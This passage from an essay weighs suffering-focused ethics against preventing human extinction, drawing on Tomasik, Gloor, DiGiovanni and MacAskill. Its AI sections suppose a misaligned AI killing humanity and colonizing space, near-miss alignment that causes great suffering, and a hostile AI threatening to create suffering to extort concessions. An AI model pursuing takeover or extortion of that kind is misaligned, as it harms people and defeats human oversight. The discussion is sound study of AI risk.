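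| Assumption | Suffering if Earth colonizes | Suffering if aliens colonize | Survival reduces suffering if p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humane values control Earth's colonization | 0.5 | 1 | Over 50% |
| Humane values have an even chance; otherwise Earth is as bad as aliens | 0.75 | 1 | Over 75% |
| Earth and aliens each have an even chance of a rogue AI that causes no suffering | 0.25 | 0.5 | Over 50% |
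| The same, but a rogue AI causes 10 units | 5.25 | 5.5 | Over 95% |

The last row uses an invented figure in Tomasik's formula. If rogue AIs cause most of the suffering, and aliens are as likely to build them as we are, then it makes little difference that we are more compassionate than aliens.

It isn't obvious that humans are more compassionate than other civilizations. Tomasik thinks humans are probably kinder than the average civilization, but he also thinks humans would be more likely to create minds like ours, whose suffering we would recognize. DiGiovanni weighs the widening of moral concern over history against genocide and factory farming.

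A less humane civilization could still cause less suffering than a human one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect alien futures to have a worse balance of good to bad, but also to contain less of anything we care about. Suppose human colonization would create one unit of happiness and one of suffering, while alien colonization would create one-third of a unit of happiness and two-thirds of a unit of suffering. Human survival would then increase suffering even if aliens were certain to replace us if we went extinct.

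### How likely are other colonizers?

We have seen no sign of aliens, which is surprising in such a large and old universe. One explanation is that intelligent life may be extremely rare, as Peter Singer reports in Common Dreams (2021), based on a 2018 paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) suggests that civilizations may exist but lose interest in exploring, because visiting thousands of similar stars would teach them little and self-replicating probes could be dangerous. Both explanations imply a low p. Our descendants might also lose interest in exploring, in which case our survival would do less to either increase or reduce suffering.

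*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden, 2019) reaches a much higher figure by treating our own existence as evidence that the universe contains many beings like us. On this estimate, others will already have colonized 95% of the reachable universe by the time we arrive. Without us, they would eventually reach about 70% of the remaining 5%. If p is 70%, it falls between Tomasik's first two thresholds, so human survival would reduce suffering if humane values were sure to guide our colonization, but not if they had only an even chance of doing so.

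More recently, Maxime Riché has estimated that other civilizations would take over at least 84% of the resources we would otherwise use. He also argues that, as far as we can tell, a civilization's expected value is about the same whether its ancestors were humans or aliens. If both would also cause the same amount of suffering, saving humanity adds at most 16% as much suffering as it would in an empty universe. Riché's 84% depends on evidential decision theory, which treats our choices as evidence about what others like us will choose. Under this theory, our choices count for more in crowded universes, which contain more copies of us.

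### Recovery after a catastrophe

If a catastrophe destroyed our civilization, human survivors might build the one that replaces it. Gloor estimated in 2018 that 80–93% of large biological or nuclear catastrophes would only delay space colonization, because survivors would eventually rebuild. He concluded that preventing all such catastrophes would make colonization 10–20% more likely. But the increase would be that large only if a catastrophe were practically certain without prevention. Assuming that an undisturbed civilization would colonize space, the increase is the chance of a catastrophe times the chance of no recovery. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, the increase is between 0.7 and 2 percentage points.

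The discussion of *Fruit picking as an existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that recovery may be less likely than this because each collapse uses up resources. Even one collapse might permanently prevent expansion to the stars. Gloor thought a lack of fossil fuels would probably slow recovery without preventing it.

DiGiovanni's condition also applies here, with the rebuilt civilization in place of the aliens. If the chance of recovery is 80–93%, preventing a catastrophe reduces future suffering as long as the rebuilt civilization would cause at least 8–25% more suffering than ours, with a higher threshold when recovery is less likely. Gloor thought it more likely than not that things would be worse after a recovery, but he tentatively judged that the benefits of greater stability wouldn't make up for the added risk from colonization. Given his own estimate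 of the chance of recovery, a fairly small difference in suffering between the two civilizations would reverse that judgement.

### When an AI replaces us

A misaligned AI that killed everyone might have good reason to colonize space, since more energy and raw materials would probably help it achieve whatever goal it had. Tomasik thinks that even a paperclip maximizer would want to do science, perhaps including experiments on sentient creatures, and would need intelligent robots to run its mines and factories. Some such AIs would cause more suffering than a human-guided civilization, while others, such as one whose only goal was to minimize deaths, might cause less.

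In this case p is close to 1, so human survival reduces suffering if the AI would cause even slightly more suffering than humans would. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think nearly all moral views would prefer colonization inspired by human values, but DiGiovanni tentatively expects an unaligned AI to cause slightly less suffering than humans would.

Hutchinson (2026) argued in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* that human extinction is one of the few events whose effects would clearly last. In a May 2026 comment, MacAskill replied that if AI takes power from humanity, it will almost certainly still spread to the stars. Even if a biological catastrophe killed every human, he thinks another species capable of advanced technology would probably evolve while Earth remained habitable. He therefore thinks there is a less than 1% chance of an event by 2100 that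 stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. He thinks there is a more than 50% chance of an event that meaningfully changes how good that life's future is.

If MacAskill is right, even eliminating every risk of such an event before 2100 would raise the chance that life from Earth ever reaches the stars by less than one percentage point. This weakens the usual case for preventing extinction, which, as Tabarrok (2022) points out in *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*, implicitly assumes that the universe would be morally empty without us. By Bostrom's figures, a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk is worth 10^28 life-years, but most of those might exist anyway, lived by other beings. The same possibility weakens the suffering-focused case against prevention, because most of the suffering that colonization brings might also happen anyway. The case for or against human survival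 would then depend on whether humans would create a better or worse future than their replacements.

One commenter asked MacAskill whether his estimate accounts for mirror life, synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which some scientists fear could spread unchecked through most living things. If mirror life arrived before advanced AI, it might leave no machines or animals that could replace us. The commenter added that the next 75 years could produce other technologies that make it much easier to destroy the world.

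## The case for s-risk reduction and for cooperation

If people give suffering special weight but can't tell whether human survival would add to it, their work on extinction risk could make things worse. DiGiovanni therefore suggested in 2021 that people this uncertain should try to improve future lives rather than raise or lower the chance of extinction.

### Why the worst futures come first

Gloor's 2018 essay uses two scenarios to explain why suffering reducers should start with the worst cases. In the first, which has a 10% chance, things go on as they are now, with all suffering confined to Earth. In the second, which also has a 10% chance, space colonization goes very wrong and creates astronomical suffering with little or no happiness. One project would turn the first scenario into a paradise. Another would only cut the chance of the second from 10% to 9%, replacing the averted futures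 with ones like the present.

Suppose a future like the present contains 1 unit of suffering and the terrible one contains a million. The first project prevents 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 units in expectation. The second prevents 0.01 × 999,999, or about 10,000 units. The second project would still do more if the terrible future were only 12 times as bad as the present. If it were a million times as bad, cutting its probability by one in ten million would do about as much good as perfecting all the futures that resemble the present.

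This comparison counts only suffering. People who also value creating happiness might care more about the chance of a paradise spread across many galaxies than about avoiding the terrible future. Gloor guesses that a view clearly favours s-risk work if it treats preventing extreme suffering as perhaps 100 or 1,000 times as important as creating the best possible happiness.

The 10% is only an assumption. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2016 paper, Althaus and Gloor argue that people underestimate s-risks because they judge each scenario separately. If fifty independent scenarios each had a 0.2% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be almost 10%. But many of the proposed scenarios depend on the same assumption, such as that digital minds can suffer. If that assumption is false, every scenario that depends on it is ruled out, so a long list of scenarios is weaker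 evidence than it looks.

### Whether s-risk work can succeed

Althaus and Gloor compare creating a very happy future without much suffering to hitting a bullseye. Avoiding the worst outcomes may be easier, since many different futures would be acceptable. They also think few people work on s-risks, partly because the subject is depressing and the victims may be strange minds that evoke little empathy. People have a more personal reason to work on extinction, since preventing it also protects them and their families. A new researcher on a neglected problem is more likely to find something useful that nobody has done.

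DiGiovanni applies this to AI in the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide. Reliably making an AI share human goals may be very hard, while preventing a few especially dangerous kinds of behaviour may require solving only part of that problem. But if that part is easy, other people will probably solve it anyway. Some s-risk work is also less neglected than it seems. For example, reducing political polarization might help, but many people already work on that for other reasons.

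One reply is that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction, as DiGiovanni concedes. This matters most to people who expect the future to be very good, since they see more value in securing it. On a lexical view, a low probability of extreme suffering can still take priority over any amount of happiness, but it matters whether s-risk work changes that probability.

A more general worry is that nobody can predict the effects of today's actions over thousands or millions of years. In response, DiGiovanni draws on MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who defend longtermism partly by pointing to persistent states, which the world would stay in for a very long time once it entered them. Extinction is one, and rule by a government or an AI with fixed goals might be another. To influence the distant future, we would then only need to predict which state we are about to enter.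 It may still be hard to tell which states lead to more suffering, so DiGiovanni also suggests helping future people act once they know more.

Gloor has since admitted that there are only very weak reasons to think we can predict s-risks in enough detail to prevent them. He still sees some hope in shaping the goals of powerful AI systems, because an agent tends to pursue its goals in many circumstances. We might know what such a system would try to do without knowing which circumstances it would face. This seems the most promising answer to the prediction problem, but it depends on understanding those systems well enough to influence their goals.

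### AI alignment and near misses

The two priorities overlap most in AI alignment. An AI that cared about suffering could run fewer or less detailed simulations than an indifferent one, or use slightly less efficient robots that were happy most of the time. So alignment could prevent a lot of suffering even if a misaligned AI would also colonize space.

Partly succeeding at giving an AI human values could be worse than failing completely. A near miss is an AI whose goals come close to human values but are wrong in a way that causes great suffering. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, but an AI that we train to care about minds could get the details wrong. Gloor gives the example of an AI that tries to create as many happy minds as possible but misunderstands what makes them happy. Something similar happened on a small scale when OpenAI tried to train a language model to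 avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug trained it to produce them instead.

The real numbers are unknown, but suppose alignment work makes an indifferent AI 10 percentage points less likely. Nine of those points go to full success, with no suffering, and one goes to near misses. If an indifferent AI would cause 1 unit of suffering, the work reduces expected suffering only if a near miss would cause less than 10 units.

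Other problems could arise even if the AI did what its makers wanted. Its makers might be cruel, or might not care about insect-like digital minds. A hostile AI might also threaten to create suffering to extort concessions from an AI that cared about preventing it.

Gloor judged in 2018 that alignment work was roughly neutral or slightly positive for reducing suffering if people gave these dangers little attention, and strongly positive if they gave them a lot. He favoured AI systems that humans could correct, and thought early systems shouldn't try to pursue a complete account of human values. DiGiovanni was more doubtful in 2023, concluding that alignment work is unlikely to be robustly positive for reducing s-risks.

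DiGiovanni thinks research on preventing conflict between AI systems is arguably a safer bet. One proposal is to give an AI a surrogate goal, an extra goal of little importance, so that anyone who threatens the AI will target that instead of something that matters. The Center on Long-Term Risk focuses mainly on this kind of work. The Center for Reducing Suffering takes a broader approach, which, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, includes work on the philosophy of suffering-focused ethics and on political changes that could make compromise easier.

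### The argument for cooperation

Tomasik argues that people who think colonization will cause astronomical suffering should bargain with its supporters rather than try to stop it. He gives four main reasons.

1. Someone will probably develop the technology anyway, and stopping everyone would take extreme measures. Those who continue will end up with most of the power, and they will tend to be people who want to colonize space.
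2. Suffering reducers can get more from a compromise than from a tiny chance of total victory. They might accept colonization in exchange for limits on spreading wildlife or running simulations that contain suffering. A compromise also protects them if they are wrong and colonization would reduce suffering, which Tomasik thinks is about 30% likely.
3. The two sides will deal with each other many times. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the best strategies were never the first to betray the other player, though they could retaliate.
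4. Hostility would damage the cause's reputation. Tomasik notes that people sometimes associate critics of technology with the Unabomber, and he fears that "suffering reducers" could become a term of abuse.

Tomasik suggests that the two sides could agree to stop funding opposing campaigns and support a shared project. Suppose one side spends $6 million a year lobbying for space colonization and the other spends $6 million lobbying against it, so the two campaigns cancel out. They could instead put the money into preventing an AI arms race, which each side considers half as valuable per dollar as winning its own campaign. Each side would then value the $12 million spent on the shared project as much as $6 million spent on its own campaign without opposition.

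If only one camp keeps its promise, the other gets $6 million from unopposed lobbying and $3 million from its share of the project's benefits. The camp that kept its promise gets the same $3 million from the project but loses $6 million because of the lobbying.

| | Colonization camp | Opposing camp |
|---|---|---|
| Both lobby | 0 | 0 |
| Both fund the project | +6 | +6 |
| Only the colonization camp lobbies | +9 | −3 |
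| Only the opposing camp lobbies | −3 | +9 |

In a single round, each camp does better by lobbying, whatever the other does. But suppose they expect to meet again, and a betrayed camp will never cooperate again. Betrayal then gains a camp $3 million once and costs it $6 million in every later round. If the chance of another round is always above one in three, each camp does better by keeping the agreement.

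The example assumes that the camps are equally strong. If supporters of colonization had ten times as much money, they would lose little by fighting and would have less reason to bargain. This is a serious problem because Tomasik predicts that they will hold most of the power. The imbalance may be a reason to seek agreements early, while both sides still need allies, and to ask for concessions that matter little to the stronger side.

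### Why not promote extinction?

During a forum debate in March 2025, John Salter wrote that the far future looked bad on average and that preventing extinction would multiply the harm. Greg Colbourn asked why Salter didn't then work to increase extinction risk. Salter replied that this would be hard to do without breaking good rules, such as not lying and not killing people. The researcher Michael St Jules pointed out that people with this view could instead argue against work to prevent extinction without breaking such rules.

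DiGiovanni gives further reasons not to try to cause extinction. The attempt would discredit the cause of reducing suffering, and it could cause a lesser catastrophe instead. Survivors might then rebuild a crueller civilization that still colonized space. Anyone unsure about suffering-focused ethics also has reason not to act on it in such an extreme and irreversible way.

Gloor adds a moral reason that doesn't depend on how much suffering the future will contain. He thinks morality includes duties to respect other people's goals as well as concern for their welfare. Most people want to live, and many want humanity to continue. Someone could prioritize preventing suffering when deciding how to help others and still have a duty not to destroy what those people care about. This answers part of the world-destruction objection, though a strict negative utilitarian would not accept such duties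 as basic.

But cooperation should require concessions from both sides. DiGiovanni argues that reducing extinction risk may be less cooperative than its supporters think, since it could increase the suffering that others are trying to prevent. Gloor suggests that people who do this work should offset some of the expected harm by also supporting s-risk reduction. His suggestion seems fair if suffering reducers should refrain from promoting extinction partly out of respect for others' values.

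### Moral uncertainty in both directions

People who aren't sure which moral view is right might give each some influence over their decisions. This usually gives a committed suffering reducer reason to view survival more favourably, and it gives a classical utilitarian reason to view it less favourably. DiGiovanni also cites MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord's observation that relieving suffering is more important than promoting happiness on some reasonable views and less important on none. That favours giving at least slight priority to suffering.

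The size of the effect depends on how we compare the views. Suppose survival would add 100 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. A classical utilitarian values this at +99, while someone with an exchange rate of 1,000 values it at 100 − 1,000 = −900. If we weight these figures by how likely we think each view is to be right, survival looks bad once we give the second view more than about a 10% chance.

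But that calculation assumes both views care equally about a unit of happiness. Suppose they instead care equally about a unit of suffering, and the second view gives happiness a thousandth of the weight. The second view then values survival at 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, and survival looks good unless we are more than 99% sure of that view. Both calculations represent the same moral views, so we can't choose between them from the numbers alone.

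One proposal for avoiding this problem is to imagine a parliament in which each moral view has seats in proportion to its probability and the members bargain. Such a parliament would probably fund some work on both risks. Its members should easily agree to reduce severe suffering when doing so doesn't reduce happiness, since severe suffering is bad on nearly every view. Preventing extinction would also have broad support, partly because extinction would kill everyone alive.

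Ord offers a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't depend on adding up future happiness. He thinks we have inherited a legacy from earlier generations and would fail them if we let it end with us. DiGiovanni replies that honouring some inherited obligations may require too much sacrifice, and that we may owe more to the victims of past atrocities than to those who wanted humanity to continue. These replies limit the duty to past generations but don't show that it doesn't exist, so it could still be a reason to protect humanity, even if preventing enormous suffering sometimes mattered more.

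### How longtermist priorities have changed

Longtermists can think that extinction gets too much attention without being suffering-focused. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, and that the average surviving future would achieve 20% of the value it could. Guaranteeing survival would raise the expected value from 18% to 20% of the best possible future, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 90%. However, even a small part of the second improvement could be much harder to achieve.

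During the Effective Altruism Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, from 17 to 23 March 2025, participants voted on whether the next person or dollar would do more good by making extinction less likely than by improving the futures in which we survive. In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, one contributor used the US government's usual value of a life to estimate that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. The contributor expected work on how resources outside the solar system will be used to remain more neglected, because far fewer people care about it. Others doubted that a value of life meant for small risks was much use in thinking about extinction.

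The forum published a chart of the final vote in *Best of*, its roundup of the week. The result is hard to interpret because voters didn't all answer the same question. In *Discussion Thread*, Tremlett (2025) defined "our" extinction as total extinction, which would exclude many AI takeovers. One voter, William Kiely, said he had ignored this definition, and Tremlett acknowledged that it was causing confusion.

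Many of those who favoured extinction work thought that improving the future was important but too difficult. Some who favoured improving the future gave suffering-focused reasons. St Jules saw no value, for future beings' own sake, in ensuring that they exist, but wanted to help the vast number who might exist anyway. Others questioned the choice between the two goals. In *jackva's quick takes*, jackva objected that most work against existential risk both prevents extinction and improves the future, and that publicly trading one off against the other could alienate potential supporters.

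By May 2026, Hutchinson thought longtermists had become much less focused on extinction and more worried about a small group of people using AI to seize extreme power. She gave three main reasons: alignment looked more promising than before, AI was progressing at a speed that gave people time to plan a power grab but governments little time to respond, and US governance had deteriorated. She also suspected that social influences played a part, and wasn't sure how far her own priorities should change. She said longtermists had written little about the reasons for such a change, with a paper by MacAskill as a notable exception.

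In a comment on her post, MacAskill reported a survey of 16 people at a summit in February. Among nine areas, they ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first, misaligned AI second, biological risks fifth, and AI wellbeing and rights seventh. The survey did not list s-risks as a separate option. MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative.

Hutchinson doesn't list the view that suffering matters more than happiness among her reasons, so suffering-focused arguments don't seem to have caused the shift she describes. The shift may still help suffering reducers, because a cruel ruler with permanent control over advanced AI could cause an s-risk. But preventing a dictatorship wouldn't necessarily protect animals or digital minds, which a democracy might also mistreat. In March 2026, Tremlett (2026) proposed a forum debate on whether a world where AI goes well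 for humans will, by default, also go well for other sentient beings (*Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*).
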